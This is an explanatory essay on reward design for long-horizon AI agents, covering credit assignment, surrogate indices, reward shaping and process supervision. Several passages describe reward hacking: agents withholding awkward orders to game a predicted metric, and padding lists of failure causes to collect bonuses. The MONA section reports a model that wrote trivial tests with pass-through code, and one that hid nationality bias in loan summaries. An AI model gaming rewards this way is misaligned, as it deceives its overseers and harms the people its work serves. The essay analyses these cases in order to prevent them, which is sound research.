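GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, which a retailer can't provide, because once one agent has fixed the address parser, the next faces a different task. Using a different retailer for each run adds the differences between retailers to the noise. The earlier figure of 110 runs on each side allowed for luck in the agent's work and for changes in weather and demand. If retailers' final failure rates also vary by about one percentage point for unrelated reasons, each side needs about 200 runs, unless the trainers can adjust for those differences.

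Running the trials at the same time helps with some kinds of luck. A snowstorm that hits all the retailers raises every failure rate, so subtracting the group average removes much of its effect. Trials spread over several years lack this protection. A strike at one carrier is harder to correct for, because it affects only the retailers that use that carrier.

The world also changes between updates. By the twelfth update, six years after the start, the carriers will have changed their systems and the developer will probably have replaced the model. A changing world is a smaller obstacle to training persistence than to training specific skills. What an agent learned about a carrier's address format may be useless by then, but the habit of writing again to a manager who hasn't replied should still help.

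A failed attempt also does more harm in a real business than in a test environment. When a model fails to fix a bug in a test environment, the trainers lose some computing time. In the earlier example, one in ten of the delivery agents that kept going broke something and left the failure rate at 6 in 100, up from 4. Among 110 retailers, that would happen to eleven. A real retailer would probably step in long before month six, which would protect its customers but also end the rollout early and spoil the comparison.

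### Replaying cases that have already ended

Trainers can avoid waiting if the outcome already exists and the model hasn't seen it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with forecasts. They chose a past date, generated yes-or-no questions about events after it, and let the model read only news articles from before it. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the reward depended on the probability the forecasting model had given to the actual outcome.

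They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 such questions, whose answers had taken from days to several weeks to emerge. With 32 questions per batch, that makes 160 updates. If they had waited two weeks for each batch to resolve, training would have taken about six years.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better than that. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Some of the gain came from better calibration, meaning the model's probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

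Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, so independent replication would be useful. An earlier paper from largely the same team, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), used about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic historical questions. Its best system, which combined seven runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on a different set of questions and earned a 10% return in simulated betting.

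Replaying questions that have already been resolved removes the wait, but each result still depends partly on luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a die. The correct probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but the result is either yes or no, so a correct forecast scores badly whenever a six comes up. Thousands of resolved questions can average this out, but a handful of six-month trials would be too few.

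The method assumes that no later information leaks into the model's inputs or earlier training, and that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The second assumption fails for the delivery agent. Old records show how the manager answered an engineer's messages, but they can't show how she would have answered the agent's. Trainers could still use the finished projects in those records to teach a model to predict which proposed fix would work. That would improve its judgement but wouldn't give it practice in carrying on after a fix fails.

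Turtel and colleagues present their method as suitable for long horizons, but these horizons are the calendar time between a forecast and the event. Each rollout consists of some reasoning and one probability, with no setbacks to work through. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes that originally took weeks to arrive, but it provides hardly any evidence about persistent effort.

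### Simulating the months

Betting is unusual in that an agent can face a long series of decisions in a replay of past matches, because a small bet doesn't affect the match. General Reasoning used this in KellyBench, a benchmark in which agents build statistical models and bet on a year of Premier League football. According to Taylor and Taylor, the frontier models they tested each started with £100,000, and all lost money.

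KellyBench is much closer to the delivery task than a single forecast is, because an agent has to notice that its statistical model is losing money, work out why and decide whether to rebuild it. However, the talk presents the benchmark as a test, so the losses show that the agents were bad at the task but not whether training on simulated seasons would improve them. The losses are also a poor measure of effort, since an agent can work hard all season and still lose to the bookmakers. Chengxi Taylor attributed the results to the industry concentrating too much on coding and procedural tasks.

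The delivery agent's trainers would need a simulator that responds to the agent's actions. A perfect one would cut each rollout from six months to the four days that the agent spends writing, so the trainers could run about 87 rounds of updates a year instead of two. With overlapping batches and a lag of eight updates, they could run about 700. The agent could also fail safely in simulation, but simulation wouldn't reduce the credit-assignment problem.

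Training in simulation also assumes that the simulated world rewards the same behaviour as the real one. Chengxi Taylor complained that current simulations leave out much of the world's complexity, including other people with their own aims. This is a particular problem for training persistence, because whoever builds the simulator decides how often a fourth attempt succeeds. If a simulated warehouse manager always answers the third message, the agent learns to send three. If the agent can fix the cause of every remaining failure, it never learns when to report that the problem lies with the carrier. The trainers could check these rates against real projects, but they would need records of what happened when people kept going. Most projects end when somebody stops, so they don't show whether further attempts would have worked.

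### Predicting the late result from early signs

The trainers could also use early measurements to predict the late result and base the agent's reward on that prediction. Economists and technology companies have studied such predictions carefully, though usually to evaluate a policy or a product change. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) used data from GAIN, a job-assistance programme in California that a randomised trial had followed for nine years. In Riverside county, the programme raised participants' average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tested whether this effect could have been predicted after eighteen months.

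The researchers used data on 13,725 people from three sites other than Riverside to fit a regression that predicted nine-year employment from background characteristics and the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They calculated this prediction, called the surrogate index, for the people in Riverside and compared the programme's participants with the control group. The estimated long-term effect was 6.1 points, very close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an overestimate of 11.7 points, because much of the programme's early benefit faded.

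The method makes three assumptions:

- Assignment to the programme was as good as random, given what the researchers knew about each person beforehand.
- The programme affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. This is the surrogacy assumption.
- The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way at both sets of sites. This is the comparability assumption.

The estimate from six quarters of data was accurate even though the data failed the researchers' test of comparability. The data did pass their test of surrogacy, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Without it, the same data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an effect of 1.1 points. The researchers could confirm that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results.

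Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices of short-term outcomes that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. A developer could do something similar for agents, but would first have to let a fair number of six-month projects finish.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the idea on a larger scale, applying the index to 200 experiments at Netflix and comparing the decisions based on it with the results after two months. Those results supported 79% of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch. The index identified 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported. That is useful for a company choosing among many small changes, but a reward based on the index would miss about a third of the successes.

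Combining the early signals matters too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, whereas predicted long-term revenue was a much better guide. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that people also use the term "surrogate index" informally for any short-run effect they treat as an estimate of the long-run one, sometimes a single metric multiplied by a conversion factor. The term therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has combined several signals.

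### Two months of listening

Spotify has used early signals to train a system that recommends podcasts. The company wants to recommend shows that people will still be listening to two months later, but a new show has no two-month record. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, used older shows to learn how listening in the first days relates to listening over the full two months. Eight days of data explained 50% of the variation between shows in average long-term listening, and a month explained 95%.

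Their algorithm updates its prediction for each show every day and recommends shows with a good chance of being the best. In simulations with real listening data, it did considerably better than an algorithm that waited for the full result. It also beat one that used only whether listeners came back on the second day, which started well but soon settled on shows that were not the best.

In a longer paper of the same name, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. A show left the catalogue at about the time its first full result arrived, so waiting for full results worked no better than relying on the second-day signal. The algorithm that used all the early signals fell short of always choosing the best show by less than half as much as either of the other two methods.

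Spotify then ran a two-month live experiment comparing a control model that had to wait 60 days for its data with one that also used partial data. For recently released shows, the second model produced nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more listening time over 60 days per recommendation seen. Across all shows, listening time rose by a little over 10%, while first listens fell slightly. This is strong evidence that early signals can replace a long wait in a real product.

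This was possible partly because Spotify had complete histories for many earlier shows. When the researchers replaced those histories with an uninformative starting assumption, the algorithm did about as badly as waiting for the full results. It also helped that each decision was a single choice. The system recommends a show and records what the listener does, so it has no long task to carry out itself. The *Surrogate Index* study did not train an agent.

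The assumptions behind a predicted result would also be more likely to fail if it were used to train an agent on a long task. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden factors affecting both early and late outcomes can make an index overstate the long-term effect. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change raises short-term engagement and lowers long-term retention. Training an agent can make these errors worse, because the agent keeps trying different behaviour and training reinforces whatever raises the prediction.

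Suppose the trainers reward the delivery agent in month one based on the failure rate that an index predicts for month six. The agent could lower the month-one rate by holding back orders with awkward addresses. If no engineer in the historical records did this, the index can't account for it and predicts a low failure rate for month six.

The index could also penalise useful work that is slow to show results. An agent that spends its first two months adding proper logging may not lower the failure rate until it finds the deeper causes. If most past projects consisted of quick patches, the index would predict a poor result for this agent, and training would teach it to patch instead. Trainers could add measurements that capture the value of the logging, but they would need past projects that included such work and ran long enough to show that it helped.

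## Can intermediate rewards show which steps mattered?

An intermediate reward helps the delivery agent only if it credits useful steps whose benefits appear late, such as adding logging. Trainers can try to derive such rewards from the final results of other attempts, or from measurable progress, such as a drop in the weekly failure rate. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether the work looks good.

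### Moving a late reward backward

A value function estimates the reward still to come from a given point in a task. Suppose the delivery project earns a reward of 1 if the failure rate in month six is 1 in 100 or lower, and 0 otherwise. The value of a situation is then the chance of success from there. If that chance is 0.3 before the agent adds logging and 0.4 afterwards, the logging gets a credit of +0.1 straight away, months before the final result.

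The trainers have to learn these values from outcomes. They could average the final results of all the projects that passed through a given situation. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each estimate toward the estimate for the next situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is any reward received in between, and α sets the size of the update. The quantity in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is positive when a step went better than the current estimates predicted.

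In a five-step version of the six-month task, the agent adds logging, tries a fix that fails, writes to the warehouse manager, tries a second fix based on her reply, and installs that fix at every warehouse. Suppose every attempt follows this path and succeeds, all values start at zero, and α is 0.5. The table gives the estimated value just before each step.

| Attempts completed | Add logging | First fix | Write to manager | Second fix | Install everywhere |
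|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one attempt, only the last situation has any value, because the reward comes right after it. On the second attempt, the value of the previous situation moves halfway from zero toward the last situation's value of 0.5. Value spreads back one step per attempt, so the starting point's value stays at zero until the fifth attempt and takes about twenty attempts to get close to its true value of 1.

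The trainers can move the reward back without running twenty attempts in a row, which would take ten years. They can repeat the update on one recorded attempt, and twenty passes would produce exactly the numbers in the table. They can also work through the recording from the last step to the first. Computation can carry a reward back over 36,000 steps this way, but the resulting estimates would put the chance of success near 100% on the evidence of a single project. Only more finished projects can make those estimates accurate.

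### What a value function must have seen

Suppose projects succeed 40% of the time when they begin with logging and 30% of the time when they begin with quick patches. If the trainers compare only final results, they need about 180 finished projects of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Temporal-difference learning can do better when different projects pass through the same situations. Suppose that by month three, the main cause of the failures has been found in 60% of the projects that began with logging and 20% of the others. Projects where the cause is known then succeed 50% of the time, and the rest 25%, however they began. The value function can learn these two success rates from all the projects together, so about 80 finished projects would now be enough.

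This saving depends on the situation in month three containing everything that matters for the final result. Predictions from early signs rely on much the same assumption, called surrogacy. If good logs also make later fixes easier, but the description of the situation records only whether the agent knows the cause, the value function will underestimate the value of logging.

The values also depend on how the agent behaves afterwards. Suppose the logs reveal a cause that takes three attempts to fix, and the third attempt works 60% of the time. The chance of success after adding the logs is 6% if the agent goes on to a third attempt in 10% of projects, and 54% if it does so in 90%. An agent that gives up easily rarely gets any use out of its logs, so even an accurate value function will assign them a low value. Training can therefore undervalue groundwork until the agent becomes more persistent.

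An accurate value function helps separate the effects of luck from those of the agent's earlier actions. If a snowstorm in month six cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss appears in month six and the agent's work in month two keeps its credit. A single final score would spread the loss over all 36,000 actions.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Trainers can also add rewards for measurable progress, which is called reward shaping. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the added rewards and neglects the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this. The trainers choose a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising each situation is, and add the following reward to every step:

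F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the added reward is simply the change in potential, and over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With a discount, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the trainers set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

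For the delivery agent, the potential could be the drop in the weekly failure rate, in percentage points. An agent that holds back orders with awkward addresses might lower the rate from 4% to 3% and gain 1 point. When those orders go out and fail, the rate rises again and the agent loses the point. Holding back orders therefore earns nothing overall, although it would have earned a reward if the reward were based on a month-one prediction.

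A milestone bonus lacks this protection because the agent keeps it even if it never solves the problem. Suppose the trainers give a reward of 0.1 for each cause of failure that the agent identifies, on top of 1 for final success. An agent that identifies three causes and solves the problem earns 1.3. An agent that lists forty trivial causes and fixes none earns 4.0, so training favours listing causes over solving the problem.

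A bonus that the agent can collect only once may still distort its choices. Suppose logging takes so much time at one retailer that it lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. With a bonus of 0.3 for logging, the expected reward is 0.7 with logging and 0.5 without it. Milestones can speed up learning, as subgoals did in the puzzle experiments by Kim and colleagues, but trainers have to make sure that reaching them doesn't make the agent less likely to finish the task.

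Potential-based shaping also penalizes giving up as soon as it happens. Suppose the potential is 0.5 once the agent knows the cause. If the agent stops there, the potential drops to zero and it loses the 0.5 at once, whereas an agent that continues keeps it for the time being. Shaping only makes the consequence arrive earlier, so if stopping was the best choice under the original reward, it remains the best choice.

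The trainers need an algorithm that uses the reward at each step. If they add up the shaping rewards and give GRPO the total, every attempt in the group receives the same extra amount (when γ is 1), and subtracting the group mean removes it. The ideal potential is the value function, because the shaped reward then equals the temporal-difference error, which directly measures how much each step helped. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy slower to learn.

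In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a step reward without this guarantee. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of its progress and receives +0.1 if the assessment is positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. Fifty positive assessments would earn 5, compared with a typical reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers acknowledge that keeping this reward would bias the final policy, so they phased it out late in training.

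With their method, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 96.9% of household tasks, compared with 86.7% under GRPO. The model reached 91.4% when it wrote the assessments but was not rewarded for them, so only about half of the gain came from the added reward.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A value function for a language model, also called a critic, is usually another large model, which takes up memory and can make training unstable. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes a value function for agents that scores an action by the chance of eventual success after it ("promise") and also considers how successive steps build on one another ("progress").

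Most of the newer methods have no critic and instead compare several attempts at the same task. Researchers often test them on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and on WebShop, the simulated shop. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier ALFWorld results for both kinds of method. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an algorithm with a critic succeeded on 54.4% of tasks and GRPO, which has none, on 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm with a critic was slightly ahead, at 80.4% to 77.6%, so critics may become more useful as models grow.

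GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds points where different attempts reached the same situation. Suppose that in two attempts the agent is in the same kitchen, holding the same plate. In one attempt it opens the cupboard and later succeeds, and in the other it goes back to the sink and later fails. GiGPO gives more credit to opening the cupboard. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld was 90.8%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, which makes it a much tougher baseline.

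HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues introduced, uses hindsight. It builds on this ratio:

ρ = (probability of the action, given that the attempt succeeded) / (probability of the action beforehand)

If the delivery agent adds logging in 20% of all projects but in 40% of the successful ones, the ratio is 2, and logging deserves extra credit. HCAPO estimates the ratio by showing the model the successful ending and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each earlier action. It compares each action's probability with the average for that attempt, caps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. It then adds the standardised result to GRPO's advantage.

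HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld with the larger model, far above GRPO but nearly level with GiGPO. On WebShop, HCAPO reached 73.8%, GiGPO 72.8% and GRPO 66.1%. The average WebShop attempt took about 5.8 steps after HCAPO training and 7.8 after GRPO training. On question answering with a search engine, where attempts had at most four turns, HCAPO averaged 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%.

Tan and colleagues found that the model readily credited the final cleaning action but sometimes gave low scores to earlier preparation, such as walking to a place or opening something. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised success on ALFWorld to 96.9%. Scoring steps in hindsight can therefore undervalue preparation even in tasks of at most 50 steps, where its connection to the result is fairly obvious. In the delivery project, thousands of actions might separate the logging from the fix it made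 possible.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same ratio without querying the model. If each action leads to exactly one next situation, and the chance of success depends only on the situation, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 25% to 50% has a ratio of 2.

GraphHCA estimates these chances by running eight attempts at a task and merging them into a graph that treats identical situations as a single point. It sets successful endings to 1 and failed endings to 0, then works backward, averaging over the actions the attempts took and applying a discount of 0.95 per step. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of this estimate. This has the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1. However, GraphHCA then standardises the credits among actions taken from the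 same situation, so the 1999 guarantee no longer strictly applies.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.4% for GRPO and 94.1% for GraphGPO, a similar method that credits steps for shortening the path to the goal. On WebShop it scored 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the best alternatives. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a vision-language model succeeded 84.0% of the time with GraphHCA and 71.1% with GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA's largest gains over the best alternatives were on the two longest kinds of ALFWorld task. This suggests that step-level credit matters more as tasks get longer, at least within this range.

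*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines GRPO's credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's credit for each step. Its method, GACA, gives step-level credit a weight of

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

where c measures how surprising the model's response was compared with its average response in that attempt. A typical response gets a weight of 0.75, and one that is at least twice as surprising relies entirely on step-level credit. The idea is that a surprising response often marks a point where the model could have acted differently.

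GACA scored 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop with the smaller model, and 98.2% and 83.6% with the larger one. These were the highest scores in the paper's comparison, but the baseline figures came from other papers, and the researchers trained only one model of each size and chose its best checkpoint. The smaller model's 96.9% came after 275 updates, up from 92.2% after 150 updates, the number Tan and colleagues used.

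The paper's own controls are more informative. Under the same training procedure, the smaller model reached 85.9% success with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6% with step-level credit alone and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture of the two. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success from 96.9% to 88.5%. So combining the two kinds of credit produced most of the gain, and placing the weights well added a few points. The 85.9% is also far above the 72.8% quoted for GRPO, so comparing GACA with that older figure would exaggerate what its credit assignment contributed.

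### Forty turns of searching

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, tested longer attempts, in which agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. When its context fills up, an agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. The training algorithm uses these citations to determine which turns receive more credit.

An agent could cite everything, so Self-Credit compares citations across attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns get extra credit. If successful and failed attempts both cite them, they get no extra credit. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite them, their penalty grows.

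The table compares results for the larger model in each study, with one benchmark for each method except HCAPO, which has two. "Best alternative" means the strongest other training method in the same comparison.

| Method | Benchmark and model size | GRPO | Best alternative | New method | Length of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | Up to 50 steps |
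| HCAPO | WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% | About 6 steps |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld, 7B | 73.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% | Up to 50 steps |
| GACA | ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 96.0% | 98.2% | Up to 50 steps |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | 33.3% | 41.4% | 47.0% | About 39 turns |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit scored 40.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32.1% for the best alternatives and 27.7% for GRPO. Its attempts averaged 38 turns, compared with 11 for GRPO. The test set had only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point gain over the best alternatives amounts to about seven questions. A smaller model that Yin and colleagues trained on other research questions scored 39.2% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with 34.3% for GRPO.

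Some of the improvement over GRPO came from the summaries, which let the agent continue after its context filled up. A method that used summaries without step-level credit scored 36.9% with the larger model and 32.1% with the smaller one, so Self-Credit's way of assigning credit accounts for the remaining gains of about 10 and 8.5 points.

More turns didn't reliably lead to better results. ECHO, which credits turns that the model chooses to keep in successful attempts, produced 63-turn attempts with the smaller model and scored 32.1%. When Yin and colleagues removed Self-Credit's extra penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model's score fell to 26.5%, slightly below GRPO's. The model searched too much and failed to commit to an answer. An agent can therefore learn to persist too long if it gets extra credit for steps that only look like progress.

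### Credit for carrying on after a failure

Most of these gains could come from recognising useful steps in successful attempts. Training persistence also requires credit for the decision to continue after a failure, including in attempts that never succeed.

Suppose a second fix has failed in each of eight attempts at the same task. Four attempts stop there. The other four try a third fix, and one of them succeeds. GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. Three of the four decisions to carry on therefore get the same penalty as the decisions to stop. Carrying on still has a higher average advantage than stopping, but only because of the one success.

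GraphHCA can do better if the eight attempts were in an identical situation and the four that carried on reached the same next one. Because one of those four succeeded, the estimated chance of success is higher after carrying on than after stopping, so each decision to carry on gets a step-level credit of +1 and each decision to stop gets −1. In the three attempts that carried on but still failed, adding GRPO's −0.38 for failure leaves that decision with +0.62.

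In its basic form, HCAPO can't show which steps mattered in a failed attempt, because it multiplies the hindsight ratio by the final reward, which is zero when the attempt fails. Hindsight also tends to make sensible mistakes look unnecessary. Once the model has seen the fix that worked, an earlier fix may seem pointless, even if trying it ruled out a possible cause. HCAPO reduces this problem by removing negative hindsight corrections from successful attempts. The drop from 7.8 to 5.8 steps on WebShop is probably an improvement for shopping, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would persist when a task required a longer search.

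Self-Credit's penalty for repeated failures could discourage useful persistence on very hard tasks. If only one attempt in a group succeeds, and by an unusual route, several failed attempts may cite a sensible line of work that the successful one didn't need. The algorithm then penalises that work more heavily. Yin and colleagues reduce the penalty later in training to allow more exploration, which should help somewhat.

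If all eight attempts fail, GraphHCA, HCAPO and Self-Credit have no success to derive credit from. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a fallback signal based on coverage for these groups. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the signal raised GiGPO's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. The gains were largest on subtasks where the model had almost never succeeded.

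This is encouraging because ordinary outcome training stalls on those tasks. But coverage is a proxy for progress, and it is probably more reliable in a small simulated house than in a company. The delivery agent could explore every folder in the codebase without getting any closer to a fix.

### From 50 steps to 36,000

The delivery project has 720 times as many actions as the longest ALFWorld attempt. Some obstacles to applying these methods at that length are just adjustable settings. For example, GraphHCA's default discount gives the same minimum score to every situation 90 or more steps from success, but trainers could use a weaker discount.

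Finding comparable situations is harder. GraphHCA merges only identical situations, and two retailers will almost never have the same code, logs and messages. If a situation occurs only once, its step-level credit is zero and the method gives the same credit as GRPO. Trainers could use broader categories, such as whether the agent knows the main cause, but then they have to decide in advance which differences matter. Self-Credit matches turns more flexibly, by checking whether searches found many of the same documents, but it assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result, whereas logging contributes almost entirely through the fixes it later makes possible.

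The number of attempts is also a problem. Tan and colleagues trained on ALFWorld for 150 rounds of 128 attempts each, or 19,200 attempts in total. At two rounds a year, the delivery agent would need 75 years to complete that many rounds. Better credit assignment could reduce the number of rounds. GraphHCA matched GRPO's final success in about a third of the training steps, but with a similar saving the delivery agent would still need 25 years.

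These methods can help when late outcomes are too uninformative, but only if trainers have many outcomes from comparable situations. They help much less when there are too few outcomes. On tasks that last hours, where trainers can run thousands of attempts, these methods could plausibly train models both to do useful groundwork and to persist after setbacks, though the published tests are too short to show this directly.

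A company with records of several hundred finished engineering projects could try to learn a value function from them and use it as a potential. The engineers presumably followed up on their logging more often than the current agent would, so the potential could reward groundwork before the agent has learned to persist. Errors in the records would not change the best policy, as long as training continued until the final result and the potential returned to zero there.

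If the trainers stopped each attempt after a month and kept the credit earned so far, the total shaping reward would be the potential at the end of that month minus the potential at the start, and the agent would learn to maximise its month-one score. Resetting the potential to zero at the end of the month would remove that incentive, but the total would then contain no information about how well the agent had done.

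## Can a judge reward good work before the outcome is known?

Trainers can avoid waiting for a result by asking a judge, either a person or another model, to rate the work in progress. This is a form of process supervision. For example, a participant in the discussion under Soares's post suggested hourly human ratings for a six-month objective.

A delivery agent that works eight hours a day for six months works about 1,440 hours, taking 25 actions in each. If the judge rates each hour, the trainers get about 1,440 ratings instead of one final score. They can also copy the code and logs from a morning in month two, let sixteen copies of the agent work from there for an hour, and update the model as soon as the judge has rated them. All sixteen attempts start from the same situation, which real retailers can't repeat. The warehouse manager probably won't reply within the hour, so the judge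 has to rate a message to her by whether it was worth sending.

### A rating is a forecast

The judge doesn't know how the project will end, so a rating has two parts:

rating = real contribution to the six-month goal + the judge's error

GRPO compares each rating with the group average, so an error that raises all sixteen ratings equally has no effect. Random errors slow learning but average out over many groups. Errors that depend on what the agent did are worse, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. For example, if the judge overestimates how often rewrites of old modules succeed, training teaches the agent to rewrite old modules even when other work is more likely to succeed.

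Forecasts have a big advantage over outcomes for training persistence, because a judge can rate attempts that continued after a failed fix above those that stopped, even when every attempt in the group fails.

A judge can also value groundwork before the agent is persistent enough to use it. In the earlier example, a persistent agent with new logs had a 54% chance of success, while one that gave up easily had a 6% chance. A judge who considers what a competent engineer would do with the logs will base their rating on a chance close to 54%, not 6%.

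If ratings like these can train an agent to persist, the second premise is false, because sustained effort can be reinforced without waiting for long-term outcomes. The participant expected hourly ratings to favor actions considerably different from those that would best achieve the six-month objective. They thought an AI trained on these ratings would be far more likely to want to take actions that the rater will think lead to the long-term outcome than to want the outcome itself. They were unsure how much this would reduce performance.

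### From steps in a proof to hours of work

Process supervision for language models began with mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding the reasoning steps, and required less labelling. But feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated that feedback, was necessary to make the reasoning correct too.

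In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps in solutions to harder problems and trained a reward model to predict the labels. When this model chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers used the reward model to choose between finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when another model is trained to score well on it.

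*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not relying on process reward models to train DeepSeek's reasoning model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels weren't good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a model trained against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes extra resources.

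All three problems affect the delivery agent too. DeepSeek lost little by dropping the step ratings, because it could check the final answers to maths and coding problems within seconds. But if the delivery agent's trainers dropped them, they would have to go back to waiting six months for the outcome.

Their judge's task is also harder than checking a proof. A line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as someone writes it, but the value of an hour spent on logging depends on what people later find in the logs and whether anyone acts on it.

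### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a strict form of training by approval in *MONA* (2025). They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Their method is close to the hourly ratings, though they weren't studying persistence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

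r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The training is short-sighted because it doesn't credit the action with any later reward, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

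Process supervision usually leaves this link in place. With ordinary training on hourly ratings, the delivery agent's work in the first hour also gets credit for the ratings in later hours. The agent could therefore gain by spending an early hour making a progress chart that makes all its later work look good. Under MONA, the reward for that hour depends only on the judge's assessment of the chart.

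Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same step-by-step rewards in each environment.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on separate,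 high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

The second environment was a loan application task. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same facts more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

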